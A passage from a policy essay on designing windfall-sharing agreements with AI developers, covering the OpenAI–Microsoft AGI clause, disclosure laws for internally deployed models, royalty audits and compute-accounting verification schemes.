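| Shares at signing | Everyone at once | 2% of the company | Nothing to fire: $6 billion of the year's profit | Nothing to fire: $2 billion of the year's profit |

The triggers that are hardest to withhold bring in the least when a windfall arrives, because Larkfield also had to budget for paying if no windfall came. The choice should therefore depend on how good detection is. If a hidden windfall has a 20% chance of ending in payment, the profit clause brings in $4 billion on average, leaving penalties aside. Shares bring in $2 billion if the company has moved its profits out and $6 billion if it has not, so the profit clause is better only in the first case. If the chance of payment is below 10%, the shares are better in both cases.

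A drafter can also set shares as a minimum and add a profit clause. Anthropic's 2026 plan has a similar structure but uses market value instead of profit.

### The AGI clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

For almost seven years, a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft depended on the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), broadly an AI system that can do most of what people can do. OpenAI would be the first to observe that capability.

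Microsoft first invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and received a right to part of its future profits, according to Mint's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission*. OpenAI also agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI" technology to Microsoft. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, explains that Microsoft's commercial rights to the technology would end once OpenAI achieved AGI. It was up to OpenAI to declare that it had done so, and at first the declaration needed no outside confirmation.

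The 2019 contract became public during Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. It defined AGI as "a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work," according to a second-hand report, techyes' *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026). Two honest experts could disagree for years about whether a system met that definition. A great deal of money also depended on the answer. Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026) describes planning documents in which Microsoft aimed for a $92 billion return on investments of about $13 billion.

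In 2023, the companies reportedly added a financial test, under which AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had systems capable of generating the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. This protected Microsoft from a declaration that OpenAI could otherwise have made freely. But the systems only had to be capable of earning the money, so someone would still have had to forecast their profits.

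The next version, announced in October 2025, took away OpenAI's sole power to decide by requiring an independent expert panel to verify any declaration of AGI (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue until the panel verified such a declaration, though the companies would spread the payments over a longer time. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing CNBC, puts that share at 20% of sales of products such as ChatGPT subscriptions.

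The same agreement reduced what depended on the declaration. Microsoft kept its rights to models and products through 2032, even after AGI. Its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel verified AGI or after 2030, whichever came first. Microsoft could also pursue AGI itself, but if it used OpenAI's technology to do so before a declaration, its models had to stay within compute thresholds well above the size of the systems used to train the leading models of the time.

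The capability trigger disappeared six months later. In April 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress," at the same percentage but with a cap on the total. Microsoft stopped paying a revenue share to OpenAI, and Microsoft's licence through 2032 became non-exclusive. Willison reads the new wording as the end of the AGI clause. That seems right, because neither the payments nor the main licence now depends on AGI.

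OpenAI and Microsoft, which have excellent lawyers and know the technology closely, replaced a capability trigger with a date, a cap and Microsoft's existing shares. This is only limited evidence against capability triggers, because the companies had other reasons for the change. OpenAI said it would bring simplicity and predictability, and did not say that AGI had proved impossible to verify. Both companies also wanted freedom to work with others.

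A developer that has promised to share a windfall gains by delaying its declaration that the trigger has been met. OpenAI had the opposite incentive, because declaring AGI early would free it from obligations to Microsoft. But an early declaration is public, and Microsoft had the money and the motive to contest it. A delay is harder to challenge because the developer announces nothing, so the beneficiary has to work out for itself that the trigger has been met.

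The 2025 panel would therefore have done little for a beneficiary. As OpenAI described it, the panel would verify a declaration after OpenAI made one. Under the same arrangement, Larkfield could keep the panel from meeting by never declaring anything. A sharing agreement should let the verifier or the beneficiary call the panel, and it could treat a refusal to submit a model as proof that the model has reached the trigger.

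A drafter could also tie payment to a declaration that the developer has other reasons to make. If OpenAI had owed the public a windfall payment under the same definition of AGI, declaring AGI to escape its obligations to Microsoft would have made that payment due. Similarly, if Larkfield tells investors that a model has replaced most of its researchers, the sharing agreement could count that statement as a declaration.

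### Promises to accept supervision or to help a rival

A governance commitment, such as a promise to accept outside supervision, needs a trigger that fires early, even if this causes false alarms. Interest can make up for a late payment, but no one can supervise what a model has already done. One option is to begin supervision at a set compute level or date, and to end it if tests show that the model falls short of the dangerous capability. Larkfield would then gain by submitting the model for testing quickly, though it might try to make the model look weaker than it is.

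OpenAI made a more unusual commitment in its 2018 Charter. It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The Charter left the details to individual agreements but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years."

This promise binds OpenAI, but the rival has the information about its own progress. OpenAI also decides whether the conditions hold. If it decides that they do, it loses its own chance of winning, so it has a reason to judge the rival too far away or too careless.

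OpenAI can't help a rival project that it doesn't know about, so a secret rival must approach OpenAI first. If Larkfield is the rival, it could remove a strong competitor and gain its help by approaching OpenAI in confidence. But it would reveal its lead, and under a capability trigger it might also have to start paying its $20 billion a year sooner.

OpenAI would need proof, because falsely claiming to be close to AGI would otherwise be an easy way to make a competitor stop. If OpenAI tested the model itself, it might learn enough to catch up. An independent evaluator could test the model instead and tell OpenAI only whether Larkfield had met the condition. The evaluator would also have to judge whether the project was safety-conscious, which is difficult when no outsider has observed its work.

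The suggested trigger makes this harder still because it is a forecast. One evaluator may put the chance of success within two years at 40% and another at 60%, and nothing they can observe that day will show which is right. A specific test result would be easier to apply, even if it matched the purpose less well. If both companies had secret models, the same evaluator could compare them, which would keep both companies from continuing to believe they were ahead.

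Keeping the promise would also end much of the secrecy, because other developers would notice if OpenAI suddenly stopped competing and would guess why. The two companies would have to decide beforehand what to tell governments and rivals, and some rivals might speed up in response.

The promise probably no longer guides OpenAI. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, found no mention of stepping aside in the principles OpenAI published in April 2026. In the new text, quoted in The Indian Express' *What does AGI mean for OpenAI now?*, OpenAI expects periods when it must "collaborate with governments, international agencies, and other AGI efforts" on serious problems before going further. This sets no condition under which OpenAI must stop competing. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but it had never given rivals a contract they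 could enforce.

### What shares solve and what they leave open

Once the beneficiary owns shares, it has a claim on its percentage of whatever Larkfield earns, including profits from a model that Larkfield has never disclosed. Other shareholders also want those profits to stay in the company, so they do some of the monitoring for free.

OpenAI's history suggests that shares should change hands early. Until 2025, the company capped what investors could earn, and its *Planning for AGI and beyond* presented the cap partly as a way to share the benefits of AI. Investors who put in $6.6 billion in late 2024 did so on terms that would turn the money into debt unless OpenAI removed the cap, Mint reports. In the restructuring of October 2025, OpenAI replaced the capped interests with ordinary shares, and its non-profit foundation received about a quarter of the company. The cap would have mattered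 most after an enormous success, but OpenAI removed it before that happened. Larkfield could press its beneficiary into a similar exchange, though it would find this harder if the beneficiary already held shares.

The main argument against shares is their cost to the firm. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that an obligation that takes effect at once costs a firm more than one that depends on an unlikely windfall, so fewer firms may agree to it. They also mention a bond that turns into shares only when the firm reaches windfall profits. That costs the firm less, but it brings back the profit trigger and the incentive to hide that it has been met.

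A beneficiary that holds shares can also be diluted. When a company issues new shares, the existing ones become a smaller fraction of the total. According to OpenAI, Microsoft held 32.5% of its for-profit business before recent funding rounds and about 27% after them. Dilution does no harm if the new investors pay a fair price, since the company receives as much money as the new shares are worth.

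Secrecy can make the price of new shares unfair. Suppose the public still values Larkfield at $500 billion, but insiders know that a hidden model makes it worth $3 trillion. They buy $100 billion of new shares at the public price. The beneficiary's stake falls from 2% to about 1.7%, and the stake's true value falls from $60 billion to about $52 billion. A right to buy enough new shares to keep its 2% would protect the beneficiary, but the beneficiary would need $2 billion in cash to use it. A promise of free shares to maintain the percentage would cost the beneficiary nothing, but new investors would pay less for their shares because of it.

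The type of share also matters. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a firm that pays its windfall in shares could sell new investors preferred shares with a stronger claim on the profits. This helps the firm raise money, but the new investors are paid before the beneficiary. Without a limit on preferred shares, Larkfield could promise most of a coming windfall to new investors.

Even a protected stake may produce no income for years. Larkfield's board decides whether to pay dividends, and it may prefer to put every dollar into the next model. The beneficiary could sell some of its shares, but if the market doesn't know about the hidden model, they would sell for less than they are worth. The beneficiary could instead ask for a minimum yearly payment, which is as hard to withhold as a fixed-date trigger.

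Voting rights might help the beneficiary influence payouts, but O'Keefe and colleagues recommend non-voting shares for the Windfall Clause, partly because companies often have defences against anyone who acquires 10% to 15% of their stock. A fund that actively managed large stakes in several competing AI companies might also attract the attention of competition authorities. Even a large stake doesn't settle how the money is used, as OpenAI's foundation shows. OpenAI is now a public benefit corporation, which must consider society's interests as well as its shareholders', but Mint notes that its board decides how to weigh them.

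The most serious gap is that Larkfield can move value out of the company, for example by licensing its best model cheaply to an affiliate that its founders own. Other shareholders would lose too, and might sue. But if Larkfield gave them all shares in the affiliate in proportion to their holdings and left out only the beneficiary, nobody else would have a reason to complain.

The agreement can reduce this risk by giving the beneficiary the same percentage of any company to which Larkfield or its owners transfer models, staff or computing capacity. It can also require an independent valuation of every deal with an insider. The beneficiary would no longer need to know how capable the best model was or when it crossed a threshold, but it would still have to find out about any transfer.

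## Deciding what the developer must disclose, to whom and when

The easiest way for the beneficiary to learn of a transfer is to require Larkfield to report it. A dishonest developer could still lie, but hiding a transfer would then require a named executive to sign a false statement every few months, not just keep quiet. The verifier can check those statements, and the beneficiary can later use them in court.

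Governments already require some reports on models that a developer has not released. Those reports cover safety, and the most detailed ones are due only when the developer releases the model.

### Why the best model may stay inside the company

An unreleased model isn't in itself a sign of bad faith. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a primer from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, predicts that companies will use their most advanced systems internally first and never release some of them. Researchers are an AI company's scarcest workers. A model that does part of their work helps to build a better model, so the leading company can extend its lead. Stix and colleagues think companies may cut back on releases to protect that advantage.

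Larkfield could therefore keep its best model private for ordinary commercial reasons, and outsiders could not tell whether it was doing so to avoid paying. The agreement needs a disclosure duty that applies as soon as Larkfield starts using the model, whatever its motive for not selling it.

Stix and colleagues define internal deployment as making a system available exclusively to the organisation that developed it, so Larkfield could escape the definition by giving one customer limited access. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by covering any model that does "privileged tasks" inside the company, such as AI research or generating training data, even if outsiders can also use the model. But its list of these tasks includes only work that shapes the developer's own research or infrastructure.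 A sharing agreement should add commercial work, such as trading or designing products, because a hidden windfall would come from that work.

### What current law makes developers report

The California State Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Its heavier duties apply to developers whose corporate group took in more than $500 million in the previous year. Larkfield is well above both thresholds, so it must publish a transparency report, with a summary of its risk assessments, when it deploys a new model. But the law defines "deploy" as making the model available to a third party, so a model used only inside the company doesn't trigger the report.

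A large developer that keeps a model in-house must send California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* explains that developers submit these summaries through a confidential online portal. The summaries are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the developer chooses.

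The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar to California's law but somewhat stricter. A developer needs the regulator's agreement to depart from the three-month schedule and must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, whereas California allows 15 days.

The New York State Legislature also requires large developers to file a disclosure statement that identifies the company and its main owners. They must renew it every two years and whenever the model's ownership changes. If Larkfield sold its best model to an affiliate, it would have to file again, which might alert the verifier. But Larkfield could license the model to the affiliate without a new filing, because a licence doesn't transfer ownership. A listed company only has to name owners of 50% or more, so the founders' stakes might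 not appear.

The European Union's AI Act sets general duties for developers of powerful models. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives them one way to show that they comply. A company that signs the code must send the EU's AI Office a risk-management framework within five business days of approving it, and a much more detailed Model Report by the time it places a model on the market.

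Parts of these documents would interest a beneficiary. In the framework, the developer must estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk level its existing models have reached. In the Model Report, according to the text reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, it must describe how it has used the model, including to develop other models, and how it plans to improve the model over the next six months. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties began in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to demand information and access to models a year later.

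| Duty | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed report on a model | Public report when a third party gets access | Same as California | Report to the AI Office when the model goes on the market |
| Regular report on internal use | Summary of risk assessments every three months, or on the developer's own schedule | Every three months, or on a schedule the regulator accepts | No separate report; a general framework covers it |
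| Serious incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

### Where the laws lose sight of a private model

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) traces the gaps in regulation to an assumption, borrowed from product regulation, that a company first develops a product and then sells it. A private model may never be sold. It may also have no clear deployment date, because engineers try it on small tasks and gradually come to depend on it.

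The laws are not always clear about when a duty starts. California and New York both require a developer to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" in-house, but neither law defines the word. In Europe, the AI Act refers only to models that a developer places on the market. Kwon and Casper think most internal models would still be covered, because an explanatory passage in the Act treats a model as placed on the market once the developer builds it into a working system. If they are right, an internal model arguably needs a Model Report too. But that argument is untested, and Kwon and Casper expect regulators to receive mainly the general framework for such a model.

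A private model can also change between reports. Suppose Larkfield assesses a model in January, then trains it further on company data every day and connects it to more internal tools. By March the model may be far more capable, even though each change was small. Under all three sets of rules, the developer judges for itself whether a change is large enough to need a new disclosure. The quarterly summary would eventually cover the model, but it wouldn't have to include the underlying test results.

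The last gap is that officials can only demand information from a company they know is covered, about a model they know exists. This would limit the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill before the US Congress that would let the government demand a developer's code, training data and model. Customers, researchers and rivals draw attention to a model in public use, but nothing prompts officials to ask about a private one. New York's register helps to identify the companies but doesn't list their models.

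Even if governments closed all these gaps, the reports would cover catastrophic risks, not the income a beneficiary needs to know about. California and New York define a catastrophic risk as one of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. A model could earn $200 billion for an affiliate without posing such a risk. The laws use revenue to decide which companies they cover, but they don't require a developer to disclose what a model earns or who receives the income.

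The penalties are small for the same reason. California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, and New York up to $1 million for the first and $3 million for later ones. Only the state's attorney general can bring the case. If Larkfield risked only a $1 million fine on top of its $20 billion debt, it could expect to gain by hiding unless the chance of being caught and made to pay was at least 99.995%. A sharing agreement therefore has to create its own duties to report money and use, with its own penalties.

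### Two cases from 2026

In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by an unreleased model. Outsiders could read the results but couldn't use the model to find out what else it could do. Publishing a manuscript doesn't give anyone access to the model, so it isn't deployment under California's definition and requires no transparency report. The same would apply if a developer used an unreleased model to design a drug and sold the patent.

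The manuscripts show how much useful work a model can do before the public has access to it. A sharing agreement should therefore require developers to report what a model produces, whether or not outsiders can use the model. The manuscripts are not a case of hidden profit, since OpenAI disclosed them voluntarily and mathematics papers bring in little money.

The second case concerns a breach on 18 June 2026 of a portal for Medicare, the US public health insurance programme. OpenAI knew of the breach in August and reported it to the government on 10 September, 84 days after it happened.

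At least 44 of those days passed before OpenAI learned of the breach. It then took between 10 and 40 days to report it, depending on when in August it found out. A 72-hour limit would have required a report by 3 September. A 15-day limit would have allowed the actual reporting date if OpenAI learned of the breach on or after 26 August. The state limits probably would not apply to such a breach, because both states define a critical safety incident narrowly, mostly by injury or catastrophic harm. The EU code is broader and gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model.

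Under most incident rules, the reporting deadline runs from when the developer discovers the problem. This is fair to a developer that was honestly unaware, but it also lets a developer postpone its duty by not looking. Capability reports have the same weakness. California asks for a summary of "any assessment," which reveals little if a developer assesses its private models rarely or superficially. The sharing agreement should say which tests Larkfield must run and how often, and set a final deadline that runs from the event itself.

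### A reporting schedule for Larkfield

Charnock and colleagues sort what developers should disclose about internal models into four categories: capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. They had safety in mind, but much of this information would also help a verifier judge whether a windfall is coming.

Disclosures about capabilities would show how an internal model compares with the developer's public ones. Charnock and colleagues would ask for its scores on a few public tests of AI research and programming, and for the share of the company's internal inference that goes to unreleased models. A rising share suggests that the company finds its private models more useful than those it sells. The developer could also report how much these models raise its staff's productivity. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that its staff reported an average fourfold rise in productivity with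 a model called Mythos Preview.

Usage covers the tasks the model does, how long it works without human direction and how much of its work people review. A safety regulator would see a model that runs unsupervised for days as a possible danger, and a beneficiary would also see it as a sign that the model can replace paid staff, the capability that Larkfield's trigger describes.

The other two categories, safety mitigations and governance, have less to do with money. Safety mitigations include the systems that monitor a model and tests of whether those systems can be defeated. Governance covers who may use the model, which uses the company forbids and how staff report problems. A list of the people with access would still help the verifier, because it would show whom to question and whether any of them work at an affiliate.

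Charnock and colleagues prioritize four disclosures because they bring large benefits with little burden on the developer. Only one of them, how far internal models are ahead of public ones, is directly relevant to a windfall. The others concern monitoring, safeguards and human review. An agreement that copied this list would therefore produce good safety reports but give poor warning of coming profits.

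The schedule below adds compute, revenue and transfers to affiliates. The deadlines are illustrative, though several follow existing rules: the states' three-month cycle, New York's 72 hours and the EU code's five business days.

| Item | What Larkfield reports | Who receives it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Each model in internal use, its scores on agreed tests and its lead over Larkfield's best public model | Verifier | Five business days after the model's first real work, then every 90 days |
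| Usage | Tasks, time spent working unsupervised, share of internal inference and anything sold that the model produced | Verifier | Every 90 days, and ten business days after a new kind of use |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring, results of stress tests and incidents | Safety regulator, with a copy to the verifier | Every 90 days; incidents within 72 hours of discovery and no later than 60 days after the event |
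| Governance | Who has access, forbidden uses and who can approve a transfer | Verifier, with a summary for the public | Every year, and 30 days after a change |
| Compute | All chips that the group owns, rents or has ordered, by site, and the size of each training run | Verifier | Every 90 days, and 30 days before a new site opens |
| Revenue | Group revenue, profit, research spending and income from affiliates | Verifier and beneficiary | 45 days after each quarter; audited figures 90 days after the year ends |
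| Transfers | Any model, licence, team, chips or cash worth over $10 million that goes to an affiliate or insider, with the price | Verifier, who tells the beneficiary if the price looks unfair | Ten business days before the transfer |

The developer needs to give advance notice of transfers because the beneficiary may be unable to undo them. If Larkfield plans to license its best model to a company that its founders own, ten business days' notice would give the verifier time to order a valuation and the beneficiary time to ask a court to stop the deal. If the agreement relied only on yearly accounts, the beneficiary might not see the shortfall in profits until more than a year after the deal.

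Even when there is nothing to report, Larkfield's chief executive should sign a statement in each 90-day report confirming that no model has reached the trigger and that the list of affiliates is complete. American securities law already makes chief executives and finance chiefs certify their company's quarterly accounts. If Larkfield must itself declare when a model reaches the trigger, it can benefit from staying silent, and the signed statement removes that advantage.

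The items also make it harder to lie consistently. Suppose Larkfield reports that 10,000 chips run its private model day and night, but lists only a few research projects and no sales of the model's output. The verifier can ask who is using the output. To hide the affiliate's business, Larkfield would have to falsify the usage report as well as the accounts, and more employees would have to know about the deception.

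Charnock and colleagues propose a new report every 90 days or whenever the developer's use of its models changes significantly, whichever comes first. They concede that the second condition relies on the developer to monitor itself, and that frequent changes might tempt it to rush its reports. One remedy, borrowed from other researchers, is to match the length of a report to the size of the change, so that a developer with little new to report can do little more than confirm its last report. They expect most of the work to come at the start, when a developer draws up its first list of internal models.

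Charnock and colleagues are less convincing on honesty. They acknowledge that a developer could understate the risks of its internal models, but think it has only weak incentives to mislead. This may be true when a report covers safety and a false statement would leave a damaging written record. Under a sharing agreement, however, a false report could save Larkfield $20 billion a year. The schedule therefore has to come with a right to check the reports, and outside auditors and protected whistleblowers have to supply some of what the reports leave out.

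### What royalty contracts do when the payer keeps the figures

Owners of oil land, mines and songs have long depended on figures kept by the party that owes them money. An oil company that leases land measures what it pumps, records the sale price, deducts any costs the lease allows, and sends the landowner a statement and a share of the money. A record company does much the same for a musician.

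The usual protection is an audit clause, which lets the owner send an accountant to inspect the payer's books. Music contracts typically allow one audit a year, covering the past two or three years of statements. The accountant promises confidentiality. If the audit finds a shortfall, the payer owes the difference, often with interest, and many contracts make the payer pay for the audit if the shortfall exceeds a set percentage.

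The evidence suggests underpayment is common when checks are weak. In 1982, a federal commission chaired by David Linowes found that oil companies on US government land were essentially on an honour system, and that hundreds of millions of dollars a year might be going unpaid. Congress responded that year with a law that strengthened audits, required companies to keep records for six years and introduced fines for false reports. Problems continued, and around 2000 more than a dozen oil companies paid over $400 million in total to settle claims that they had undervalued oil from federal land, sometimes by using prices from sales to their own affiliates.

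Royalty auditors and artists' lawyers gave a similar account at hearings in the California Senate in 2002, testifying that audits almost always found money owing. Artists pay for an audit when they expect it to find something, and the witnesses worked for artists, so the testimony doesn't show that almost every royalty statement is wrong. The oil settlements were not findings of guilt either. But the errors that come to light mostly favour the party that prepares the figures.

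A dispute over natural gas in Alabama shows why an audit clause needs a penalty. In 2003, a jury ordered ExxonMobil to pay the state $11.9 billion, nearly all of it in punitive damages, for underpaying royalties. The evidence included an internal memo in which a company lawyer discussed the likely audit and lawsuit. In 2007, the Alabama Supreme Court removed the punitive damages and left about $52 million. It found no fraud, because the state had audited the company's figures rather than relied on them.

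ExxonMobil therefore owed roughly what it should have paid originally, plus interest, so F in the deterrence condition was close to zero. The beneficiary's audit also weakened its claim for anything more. A sharing agreement can avoid this result by setting the penalty in the contract and stating that the beneficiary relies on Larkfield's reports even when it audits them.

Larkfield's audit clause should be broader than an ordinary royalty clause, covering every affiliate and keeping old accounts open to audit for at least six years. Larkfield might pay for any audit that finds a shortfall of more than 5%, which is $1 billion on a debt of $20 billion. The auditor should also be allowed to inspect usage and compute records, because the accounts alone don't show which model earned the money.

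An oil auditor can compare a producer's books with pipeline records and market reports, because the oil passes through a meter and sells at a price that other producers also receive. Larkfield's auditor lacks these checks, because no meter measures the value of an AI model's work and a private model has no market price. The nearest equivalents are chip counts and electricity bills, which show how much work the model could have done but not what it was worth.

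### Reasons to keep some of it confidential

Larkfield would object to parts of the schedule, sometimes with good reason. Its usage report could show rivals where AI helps most in training the next model, and its compute report could reveal a new training run months before launch. Public compute figures might also lead rivals to speed up. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving the public only broad summaries and sending the details to regulators or trusted outsiders. SB 53 likewise lets a developer remove trade secrets from what it publishes, but it must say what kind of information it removed and keep the full version for five years.

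A trade secret is a weaker reason to withhold information from the verifier, who can sign a confidentiality agreement and has no competing product. Larkfield might reasonably object to a particular reader, such as an auditor who also advises a rival, but it shouldn't be able to object to every reader, because the most valuable secrets are also the best evidence of a windfall.

Model theft is a more serious risk. A thief who copies the file has the whole model, and a list of sites and safeguards would help a thief plan. But the verifier doesn't need a copy of the model or a plan of Larkfield's defences. It can keep a cryptographic hash of the file, a short code that changes if any part of the file changes and can't be used to rebuild the model. If the verifier later finds a model at an affiliate, it can compare hashes to check whether the file is an exact copy, which would prove a transfer.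 A slightly altered copy would have a different hash, so a mismatch is only weak evidence that no transfer took place.

A store of reports on several developers would attract spies, so the verifier should collect only what it needs, and the safety regulator can hold the details of monitoring systems. Stix and colleagues also recommend sharing sensitive information only with selected recipients, such as cleared staff and government agencies. They suggest that governments could offer energy supplies or better security in return for transparency, which would reward Larkfield for cooperating.

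If the beneficiary holds shares, securities rules also limit what the developer can tell it. A listed American company generally can't give important unpublished information to a shareholder who is likely to trade on it, unless the shareholder agrees to keep it confidential. A shareholder who agrees can't trade until the information is public. If the beneficiary's fund managers read a capability report on a valuable hidden model, they could no longer buy or sell Larkfield's shares, even if the fund needed cash. The verifier should therefore keep the details from the fund managers.

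This separation is hard to maintain after the trigger fires. An obligation to pay $20 billion a year matters to Larkfield's shareholders, and Larkfield would probably have to disclose it to them. That helps the beneficiary, because a listed company would find it hard to admit the debt in private and later dispute it.

### Public, regulator-only and escrowed reports

Public reports have the widest range of readers, including former employees, suppliers and rivals who may notice a false figure that no official would question. But Larkfield would write such reports cautiously, and Charnock and colleagues warn that pressure to publish can discourage a company from examining itself closely. Public reporting works best for figures that a listed company already prepares, such as revenue and profit, and for a yearly statement that Larkfield has complied with the agreement.

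A regulator can receive much more detail, but the beneficiary may never learn what the reports contain. California exempts internal-use reports from its public-records law and restricts them to officials who need to know. New York's regulator may share its summaries with other government bodies, which might include a public wealth fund but not a private charity. Officials may also have no interest in a private contract. The agreement should therefore give its own verifier the right to receive reports directly from the developer, even where a regulator already receives similar ones.

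Escrow is a third option, useful for information that Larkfield is unwilling to show anyone yet. Each quarter, Larkfield would seal a full report, including raw test results, and deposit it with an independent agent. It would also give the beneficiary a hash of the report. Larkfield should add a long random number to the report before hashing it, so that nobody can guess the contents of a short report and check the guess against the hash. The agent would open the report on a fixed date, or earlier if an arbitrator found good reason to. Anyone could then recompute the hash and confirm that Larkfield had not altered the report since depositing it.

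An escrowed report is useful evidence in a later dispute. If Larkfield claims in 2030 that nobody knew in 2028 how capable its model was, the report shows what Larkfield recorded at the time. If Larkfield left out the test results, the omission is a separate breach. But nobody reads the report when it arrives, so escrow gives no warning, and Larkfield may have moved the money by the opening date. Limiting the seal to two years would be a reasonable compromise, since technical secrets in AI lose value quickly and a claim for unpaid money can be brought later.

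For Larkfield, the verifier should receive most of the schedule immediately, and escrow should hold only raw test results and training methods. Notices of transfers to affiliates should never go into escrow, because the beneficiary needs to act before the transfers happen. The compute report should also go straight to the verifier, which can check it against the machines themselves.

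## Checking how declared computing capacity is used

Larkfield's compute report lists 100,000 chips and describes what they did over the last 90 days. The verifier can visit the sites and count the chips. Checking whether they did the declared work is harder, because a chip running a secret model looks just like one processing customers' questions.

The usual proposal is compute accounting. The developer keeps a register of what its chips did, and the verifier checks it and calculates how much chip time remains unexplained. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe the aim as showing that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation.

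### The sum for Larkfield

The earlier figure for what Larkfield's chips can do in a 90-day training run comes from multiplying the number of chips by their top speed, the share of that speed they reach in practice, and the length of the run in seconds:

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 3.1 × 10^26 FLOP.

The verifier can count the chips, look up their top speed and time the run. The 40% utilization figure is harder to check, because chips spend part of their time waiting for data or for each other, and Larkfield knows best how much. If Larkfield reports 30% when the true figure is 40%, its register will show 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP and omit 0.8 × 10^26, which is about 80% of the 10^26 trigger discussed earlier.

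An accurate register limits how large a secret training run on the declared chips could have been. Suppose the verifier confirms how 95% of Larkfield's 216 million chip-hours were used. The other 5% could perform about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in the 90 days. At that pace, a secret run of 10^26 FLOP would take about 19 months, so a 5% gap is tolerable for training.

### Why inference records matter as much

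The same 5% gap is far more serious if Larkfield uses those chips for inference. Under the earlier assumptions, they could run 25,000 copies of the best model around the clock. A model makes money only when it runs, and if it runs on declared chips, the inference records should show it.

A verifier that checked only training would miss one of the most likely ways to cheat, in which Larkfield trains its best model openly and then runs it for an affiliate. Checking inference also gives the verifier more chances to detect cheating, because a training run ends after a few months, while a hidden business has to keep its model running for as long as it wants the income.

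For each model, the inference register should give a hash of the file, the chips that ran it, the number of tokens it produced and who received them. The verifier can then compare the totals. If 10,000 chips together produce 2.5 million tokens a second, they produce about 19 trillion in 90 days. If the records of customers and staff explain only 10 trillion, Larkfield has to account for the rest. There may be an innocent explanation, because inference speed varies a good deal with the length of the requests and how the developer groups them. The gap would therefore be a reason to investigate further, but wouldn't prove a breach on its own.

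These checks work only while the model stays on chips the verifier knows about. Scher and Thiergart say monitoring inference is difficult because the verifier must know of every copy of the model. They suggest security strong enough to keep the model file inside a data centre, which the verifier then monitors closely.

Scher and Thiergart also favour limits on the connections between groups of chips. For example, 128 chips might have fast links to each other but only a slow link to the outside. The slow link could carry the text a model produces but not the much larger flow of data that chips exchange when training a model together. They think engineers could build this with small changes to existing equipment, and the verifier would not need to see any code.

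A slow network link doesn't prevent someone from copying a model out. The text that 10,000 chips generate comes to roughly 10 megabytes a second. A link just fast enough to carry that text could also carry out a two-terabyte model in a little over two days if nobody checked the traffic.

### Shavit's scheme of logs, transcripts and reruns

Much of the work on checking registers starts from Shavit's 2023 paper *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Chinchilla is a language model). Its scheme is meant to let governments enforce rules on large training runs without seeing the developer's secrets. It assumes a developer that will cheat only if it can still appear to comply, which describes Larkfield well.

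1. At random moments, perhaps once every ten days, the chip's built-in software pauses it and copies the part of the model in its memory. The developer can't predict the moment, so it can't swap in a harmless model beforehand.
2. The chip calculates a hash of the copy and stores it where the developer cannot change it. The developer keeps the copy itself.
3. While it trains a model, the developer saves a transcript. This contains the settings, the training data in order, and checkpoints, which are copies of the whole model at regular intervals.
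4. An inspector picks chips at random from a register of owners, checks their serial numbers, looks for signs of tampering and collects the hashes.
5. For each hash, the developer must produce the matching copy and the transcript of the run that it came from.
6. The verifier reruns a few short stretches of the training. It starts from one checkpoint, trains on the data that came next, and compares the result with the following checkpoint. Small differences are acceptable, because the same chips never repeat a long calculation exactly.

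The scheme relies on a model having so many possible values that a developer is very unlikely to find a second, innocent training history that ends in exactly the numbers an inspector found on a chip. If the transcript is genuine, the verifier can work out how much compute the run used and what data went into it. The verifier can also test the finished model, which would help with a capability trigger.

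To protect trade secrets, the developer at first hands over only hashes of the transcript. The reruns happen later on a small, isolated cluster that both sides trust. Shavit would also require every run to begin from random numbers that anyone can regenerate from a short code, so that Larkfield couldn't split a large run into stages and declare each as a separate run below the threshold.

Few inspections are needed to catch a large run. If an inspected chip has a chance x of holding an incriminating copy, the number of inspections that gives a chance p of finding at least one is

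n = ln(1 − p)/ln(1 − x).

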